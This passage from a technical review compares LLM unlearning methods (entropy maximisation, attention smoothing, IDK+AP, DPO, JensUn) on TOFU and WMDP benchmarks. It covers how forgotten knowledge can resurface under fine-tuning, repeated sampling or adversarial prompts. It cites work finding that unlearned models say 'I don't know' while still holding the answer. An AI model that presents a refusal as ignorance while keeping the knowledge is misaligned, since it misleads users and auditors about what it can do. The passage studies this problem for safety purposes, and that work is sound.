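ME+GD scores best on all four measures of leakage. Without token entropy, the harmonic means would be about 96 for ME+GD and 79 for attention smoothing. ME+GD falls behind when token entropy is included only because its replies are repetitive, and the repetition increases with the size of the task. Its token entropy falls from 43.81 on forget01 to 35.17 on forget05 and 14.89 on forget10, while the new FE falls from 75.04 to 70.15 and 45.95. Repetition also explains ME+GD's score of 48.10 on real people.

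A method that maximizes the entropy of a model's predictions can still produce text with low token entropy. A nearly flat distribution still has a most likely token, and a program that always picks the most likely token may pick the same one repeatedly. In Yuan and colleagues' example, a model with random weights answers a question about book titles by repeating the Portuguese word "depois" to the end. If the program instead drew tokens at random from a flat distribution, nearly all of them would differ and token entropy would be close to 100, but the reply would be no easier to read. The new FE therefore penalizes repetition but can miss other kinds of gibberish.

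A model that stays fluent after unlearning can state falsehoods confidently. Zare Zade and colleagues asked each model to name an author born in Astana in 1952, whose name in the dataset is Nikolai Abilov. The attention-smoothing model answered "Yevgeny Grinch". Yuan and colleagues rejected the retrained model as an ideal because of this kind of falsehood. The ME+GD model also replied fluently, but its answer, "Nikolai Abkov", is close enough to the true name to count as a partial leak. That reply cannot be typical, given the average token entropy of 14.89, but it shows that ME does not always produce noise. The difference could also come from the training, since the ME formula in Zare Zade and colleagues' paper reverses the KL divergence and covers only the answer tokens.

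A company could detect gibberish in a deployed chatbot's output and replace it with a stock refusal. This would hide the gibberish from ordinary users, but not from anyone who has the model's weights.

### Hazardous knowledge

ME has done less well at removing whole fields of knowledge. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested it on the biology and cybersecurity questions of WMDP while comparing ways to build a forget set, including expert selection and textbook chapters written by GPT-4o-mini. They measured the effect on general performance as the average percentage change on three general benchmarks.

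With the expert biology set, Mistral-7B's accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 67.5% to 38.8% (guessing would give 25%), and its general scores fell by 12%. With the same forget set, RMU lowered accuracy to 30.9% and general scores by about 5%. The textbook chapters worked less well than the expert set for biology but better for cybersecurity, where accuracy fell from 41.5% to 27.6% and general scores again fell by about 12%.

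The results differed for Llama 3.1 8B, where only the expert set substantially lowered the biology score, from 72.8% to 47.1%. The model's general scores also dropped by 21%, and its TriviaQA accuracy nearly halved, from 51.8% to 27.0%. None of the five cybersecurity sets changed its cybersecurity score by more than half a percentage point.

Zhu and colleagues left ME out of their main experiments because the models did not stay fluent in preliminary runs. Better settings may exist, but it probably matters that hazardous biology shares most of its vocabulary and concepts with ordinary biology, while the facts about 20 invented authors in TOFU are few and separate from everything else. Flattening the model's predictions on hazardous biology is therefore likely to disturb its predictions on ordinary biology.

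### Whether the knowledge comes back

A model can make flat predictions and still have the knowledge in its weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) studied small models unlearned with essentially the same loss, a KL divergence to the uniform distribution plus ordinary training on the retain set. The models appeared to have lost the unwanted ability, but further training on the forgotten material restored it quickly. Two other unlearning methods had the same weakness, as did a model trained to match, almost perfectly, the outputs of one that had never seen the material. The problem therefore seems to come from adjusting an existing model's behaviour, whatever the target.

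Distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an old one, slowed the recovery. When Lee and colleagues distilled an unlearned model into a network with random weights, the new model kept the wanted abilities and regained the unwanted one much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. But distillation takes a great deal of computation, so it loses much of unlearning's advantage over retraining. Starting from a partly randomized copy of the unlearned model takes less computation but gives less protection.

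*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng et al., 2025) cautions that some recovery tests themselves teach the model new information. A model that recites forgotten facts after being trained on them may have learned them again. This objection applies less to Lee and colleagues, who gave the same further training to unlearned models and to models that had never seen the material. The unlearned models improved faster, so they must have retained some of it.

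### Lowering entropy instead

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose lowering entropy on the forget set, the opposite of ME, to guard against repeated sampling. Chatbots usually draw their words at random from the predicted distribution, so a user who asks the same question many times gets many different replies. If each reply has a 1% chance of containing the secret, the chance that at least one of 100 replies contains it is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. A model with low entropy gives nearly the same reply every time, so a user gains little by asking again. That reply must already be harmless, because lowering the entropy of a model that still prefers the true answer would only make the leak more reliable.

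The two proposals conflict less than they seem to. Under a perfectly flat distribution over Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, the chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is about $10^{-45}$, so no practical amount of sampling would find it. The risk arises when the model is uncertain but still favours the true answer, as with the prediction (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). ME+GD doesn't quite flatten the distribution. On forget10, the true answers kept an average probability of 0.0098, roughly 300 times what a flat distribution would give a token. Tests of ME should therefore sample many replies per question, which tests of FE don't need to do.

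*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) also raises entropy, but it evens out the probabilities of only the most likely tokens. Most of the vocabulary is already very improbable, and making those tokens more likely adds noise without hiding more information. Restricting the change should disturb the model less, but it also leaves the true token with a higher probability than flattening the whole vocabulary would. If the true token is one of ten equally likely candidates at each step, a three-token name has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each reply, and a user who samples 1,000 replies has about a 63% chance of seeing it.

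## Preserving answers while the model learns to refuse

Yuan and colleagues designed the answer-preservation (AP) loss to stop refusals from spreading from the forget set to similar questions in the retain set.

### Why refusals spread

Untargeted methods such as NPO lower the probability of the true answers in the forget set, but also of similar answers in the retain set. GD counters the drop in the retain set by raising the probability of those answers. IDK instead makes refusals more likely on both sets, while barely lowering the probability of any true answer.

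With IDK+GD on forget05, the correct retain-set answers still had an average probability of 0.74 after unlearning, but the model's replies had a ROUGE of only 0.01. During training, ROUGE fell at almost the same rate on the retain set as on the forget set. This can happen because the answer and the refusal compete mainly at the first word. Suppose the correct answer starts with "The", at a probability of 0.45, and the refusal starts with "I", at 0.50. A model that always picks the most likely word will refuse, even if it would have completed the answer perfectly after "The".

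GD does hold refusals down indirectly, since raising the probability of "The" leaves less for "I". In these tests that was not enough.

### The AP loss

Let $x$ be a question from the retain set, $y$ its correct answer and $y'$ a randomly chosen rejection template. The loss is

$$L_{\text{AP}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p(y'|x)}{p(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

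The answer preservation (AP) loss depends only on how probable the refusal is relative to the answer, and it approaches zero as the answer becomes relatively more probable. IDK+AP adds this loss to the IDK loss with equal weight. Both losses use the same 100 refusal templates, which the IDK loss makes more likely on the forget set and the AP loss makes less likely on the retain set.

The gradient shows how the loss works:

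$$\nabla L_{\text{AP}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[W\left(\nabla\log p(y'|x) - \nabla\log p(y|x)\right)\right], \qquad W = \frac{1}{1+\left(p(y|x)/p(y'|x)\right)^{\beta}}.$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient. The term with $y'$ therefore lowers the probability of the refusal, like gradient ascent, while the term with $y$ raises the probability of the correct answer, like GD. The weight $W$ scales both according to how secure the answer is. Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, which gives these values:

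| Answer's lead over the refusal in log-probability | $W$ |
|---|---|
| 58 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| −10 | 0.73 |

A lead of 58 means that the answer is about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the refusal. Such ratios are possible because $p$ is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a reply. With a lead that large, AP does almost nothing. As IDK makes refusals more likely, the lead shrinks and the protection grows. With $\beta = 1$, a lead of 10 would give a weight of only 0.00005, so AP would hardly act until the refusal was nearly as probable as the answer.

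GD trains on the correct answer with a constant weight of 1, whereas $W$ is always below 1. AP therefore never trains on the answer more strongly than GD does, so its advantage must come from lowering the refusal's probability and leaving secure answers alone. Gradient ascent on the refusal is safe in AP because $W$ shrinks towards zero as the refusal becomes improbable.

The formula protects long answers more than short ones. At a probability of 0.9 per token, a 10-token answer has a log-probability of about −1 and a 100-token answer about −10.5. The longer answer has a smaller lead over the same refusal, so its $W$ is larger.

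AP resembles DPO, but it trains the model to favor the true answer over the refusal on the retain set, while DPO does the reverse on the forget set. DPO also divides each probability by its value under a reference model, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, and the weight then depends on how much the model has changed. AP uses the probabilities themselves and, like ME, needs no reference model, which saves memory.

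### Results on TOFU

AP makes little difference to utility when the model has to forget only two authors, and a very large one when it has to forget 10 or 20:

| Method | forget01 MU | forget01 FE | forget05 MU | forget05 FE | forget10 MU | forget10 FE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO+GD | 0.756 | 0.534 | 0.000 | 0.824 | 0.000 | 0.804 |
| DPO+KL | 0.758 | 0.538 | 0.000 | 0.834 | 0.000 | 0.842 |
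| IDK+GD | 0.671 | 0.770 | 0.000 | 0.795 | 0.058 | 0.760 |
| DPO+AP | 0.759 | 0.473 | 0.717 | 0.546 | 0.699 | 0.538 |
| IDK+AP | 0.758 | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.748 | 0.747 | 0.743 |

On forget10, the IDK+GD model answered the question about the romance author from Kingston with "That's a mystery to me as well." The IDK+AP model named Jordan Sinclair, matching the reference answer word for word. Zare Zade and colleagues reran IDK+AP and obtained nearly the same utility, with an MU of 0.742 on forget10.

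IDK+AP still degrades some retain-set answers. On forget10, its retain-set replies have a ROUGE of 0.71 and an entailment score of 0.63, compared with 0.86 and 0.78 for ME+GD. Its MU is slightly higher, though, at 0.747 compared with 0.736, because it does better on the questions about real authors and world facts.

AP also works with DPO as the forget loss. It raises DPO's utility on forget10 from zero to 0.70, but the model forgets much less with DPO+AP than with IDK+AP. This is probably because DPO's updates weaken once the refusal's probability has risen enough relative to the true answer's, whereas IDK keeps raising the refusal's probability until it is close to 1.

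When Yuan and colleagues used LoRA on forget01, DPO+GD had a higher average of MU and FE than IDK+AP, 0.726 against 0.716. DPO+GD forgot more (an FE of 0.765 against 0.675) but kept less utility (an MU of 0.687 against 0.757). On the two larger tasks with LoRA, IDK+AP averaged about 0.75 and no targeted baseline exceeded 0.63. The baselines also failed differently with LoRA. On forget10, DPO+GD kept an MU of 0.731 but its FE was only 0.397, so it had mostly not learned to refuse.

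### Results on real people

When the task was to forget 20 real people, the other three targeted methods had an MU of zero on unseen neighbours. IDK+AP had an MU of 0.531, down from 0.615 before unlearning, and an FE of 0.824. The share of replies about neighbours that entailed the true answer still fell from 63% to 44%.

Scores fell considerably outside the neighbourhood, from 0.511 to 0.336 on TriviaQA and from 0.361 to 0.271 on TruthfulQA, the lowest TruthfulQA score of any targeted method. With LoRA, IDK+AP avoided most of this loss, scoring 0.471 on TriviaQA and 0.362 on TruthfulQA, while FE stayed at 0.824.

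The LoRA experiment also suggests that AP disturbs a model less than GD does. The model trained with IDK+AP reached an MU of 0.535 even though it also learned to refuse, while the control trained only with GD reached 0.482. This may be because AP puts little weight on answers that the model already strongly prefers to a refusal, and so changes them little.

### When the retain set runs out

IDK+AP kept its utility through ten successive requests, each to forget 1% of TOFU. In the series of 5% and 10% requests, utility declined over the last few requests and was close to zero once 90% of the data had been unlearned.

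The model could still answer questions about the authors in the retain set, where ROUGE and the entailment score stayed stable. MU fell because the model did worse on real authors and world facts. Yuan and colleagues conjecture that with fewer retain examples, the correct answers more easily become much more probable than the refusals. $W$ then becomes small, and little remains to stop refusals from spreading to other questions.

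This is plausible. Only 400 of TOFU's 4,000 question-answer pairs remain in the retain set at the ninth 10% request. Those 400 were also in the retain set for all eight earlier requests, so the model has had many chances to learn them. But 400 questions about 20 invented authors may also be too narrow a sample of what the model should still answer.

Yuan and colleagues largely prevented the decline by adding random examples from Alpaca, an unrelated dataset of general instructions, to keep the retain set at 2,000 examples after the fifth request. This result fits both explanations, because the Alpaca examples are less familiar to the model and also more varied. Recording $W$ during the series would help distinguish between the two explanations.

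### Whether a refusal counts as forgetting

IDK+AP's FE of 0.743 on forget10 combines two very different results:

| IDK+AP on forget10 | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.043 | 0.714 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.082 | 0.888 |
| Entailment score | 0.017 | 0.633 |
| Probability | 0.696 | 0.892 |
| Truth ratio (rescaled) | 0.445 | 0.462 |

ROUGE, cosine similarity and the entailment score depend on the text the model generates, and all three are close to zero on the forget set. The other two metrics depend on the probability the model assigns to the true answer. The model still assigns an average probability of about 0.70 to the answers it should have forgotten, compared with 0.0098 under ME+GD.

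Part of that 0.70 comes from words that are easy to predict, such as an author's name repeated from the question. The truth ratio is better evidence because it compares the true answer with similarly worded wrong answers. It is almost the same on both sets, which suggests that the model favors true answers over wrong ones nearly as strongly for forgotten authors as for the others.

A model can refuse and still give the true answer a high average probability, because the score measures each token's probability given the correct tokens before it. If the first token of a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.01 and the other 19 each have 0.73, the average is 0.69. The model will refuse when it begins the reply itself, but it may well complete the answer if it is given the opening words.

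Refusal may be enough for an ordinary user. The reply is readable and does not invent personal details, such as a parent's profession, and fewer than 2% of IDK+AP's forget-set replies entailed the true answer. A person who asked for erasure could also check a refusal more easily than a string of random characters. This argument is strongest when a company serves the model through its own chat interface and nobody outside the company can inspect the weights or control how a reply begins.

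Evidence from 2026 weakens the case that the knowledge is gone. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested IDK+AP and found that the model said "I don't know" when asked about the forget set, but kept high accuracy on the same questions when probed in a different way. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that knowledge is missing. They also gave refusal training to a model from which RMU had already removed the knowledge, but its refusals were still unreliable, and their consistency over several turns of conversation dropped to around 40%. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) also criticizes refusal methods for leaving the unwanted knowledge accessible, and proposes combining refusal with erasure.

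*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap in models that handle both images and text. Their method trains the model to say it lacks the information and, separately, lowers the probability of the words that contain the secret. They tested it on fictitious people with photographs and biographies, using four-option questions that did not allow a refusal.

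The full method scored 15.8% on these questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. Without the part that suppresses knowledge, accuracy was 50.0%, but refusal quality was only slightly lower (4.10 out of 5, against 4.42), so the two models would be hard to tell apart from their refusals alone.

A score below 25% could mean that the model had learned to avoid the right answer, which would help someone identify it. To check this, Chen and colleagues ranked the four options by the model's preference. Always choosing the option at the same rank gave the right answer at most 30% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Their goal, which they call "honest ignorance", is for the model to lack the knowledge and say so.

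Training a model to refuse can also accompany much deeper forgetting. Singh and colleagues developed JensUn, which trains the model to reply "No idea" to forget-set questions. It uses a bounded loss, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, on both the forget and retain sets. On 100 questions about little-known historical events, the share the model could answer in at least one wording fell from 76% to zero. Only 4.2% of its replies to related retain-set questions were refusals or otherwise degenerate. When they trained the model with JensUn for twice as long and then fine-tuned it on the retain set, it recovered only 3% of the forgotten answers.

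Plain refusal training did far worse in the tests on famous people. The model could still answer 74.8% of the forget-set questions when asked in at least one wording, compared with 78.6% before unlearning. The tests did not include IDK+AP, but the contrast shows that the choice of loss matters as well as the reply.

### Hazardous knowledge

On WMDP, IDK+AP cut the entailment score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.70 to 0.07. Fan and colleagues found that the forgetting barely weakened under adversarial prompts that an automated search had optimized to recover the knowledge.

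That resistance is less impressive than it sounds. Fan and colleagues measured it by accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which refusal methods had lowered less than the other methods had, so an attack had less to restore.

IDK+AP nevertheless ranked lowest of the 12 methods on forgetting and utility combined. The ranking gives equal weight to forgetting and utility, and within each to multiple-choice questions and free-form answers. DPO ranked highest among the refusal methods, and its scores on school mathematics and instruction following stayed close to the original model's.

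Fan and colleagues blame IDK's strict log-likelihood loss, which pushes the model towards a fixed refusal, whereas DPO only trains it to prefer the refusal to the true answer. Singh and colleagues' analysis supports this. They show that, for a target token with probability $q$, the total size of the log-likelihood gradient on the logits is $2(1-q)$. A refusal token with a probability of 0.001 therefore produces a gradient of almost 2, the maximum, while the Jensen–Shannon loss gives about 0.007. In their experiments, log-likelihood training towards a refusal damaged the model early on, and it did not recover. IDK+AP may be especially vulnerable to this damage, because correct answers are much more likely than refusals at the start, so $W$ is close to zero and AP is barely active while IDK is at full strength.

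To test their explanation, Fan and colleagues trained with DPO for a few epochs before switching to IDK+AP. This warm start improved utility, and the model still forgot effectively. Refusals were presumably more probable by the switch, so the first IDK updates would have been gentler. Fan and colleagues treat the result as evidence about the mechanism and do not recommend the warm start in general, since they tried it on only one pair of methods.

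The retain data may have contributed to the poor result. GPT-4o rewrote the hazardous biology texts as questions and answers for the refusal methods, but the retain set remained plain passages from Wikipedia. AP is meant to compare a correct answer with a refusal to the same question, but an encyclopedia passage contains no question. The model could satisfy both losses by refusing questions and continuing passages, which would lower its score on any question-answering benchmark.

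Unsuitable retain examples cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO kept its utility with the same data and the warm start helped without changing the data. But IDK+AP is more vulnerable to such examples, because AP is the only part of it that protects other answers. A fairer test would use ordinary biology questions with their correct answers.

### Adding attention smoothing

Zare Zade and colleagues tried to remove more of the content behind the refusals by combining IDK+AP with attention smoothing. Under their stricter FE, the high remaining probability of the true answers costs IDK+AP heavily. The combination scored much higher on forget10:

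| Method on forget10 | MU | FE (redefined) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDK+AP | 74.2 | 61.3 | 67.8 |
| Attention smoothing + GD | 73.8 | 78.7 | 76.3 |
| IDK+AP with attention smoothing + GD | 75.6 | 86.9 | 81.3 |

The combined average was 81.2 with KL in place of GD. Zare Zade and colleagues conclude that smoothing removes factual knowledge that IDK+AP leaves in the model. The higher FE only partly supports this, because FE does not include the kind of multiple-choice test that exposed hidden knowledge in other models that had learned to refuse.

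The benefit also depends on how much the model has to forget. On forget05, the combination averaged about 80, compared with 76 for smoothing alone. On forget01, smoothing alone did slightly better, averaging about 80 compared with just under 79 for the combination.
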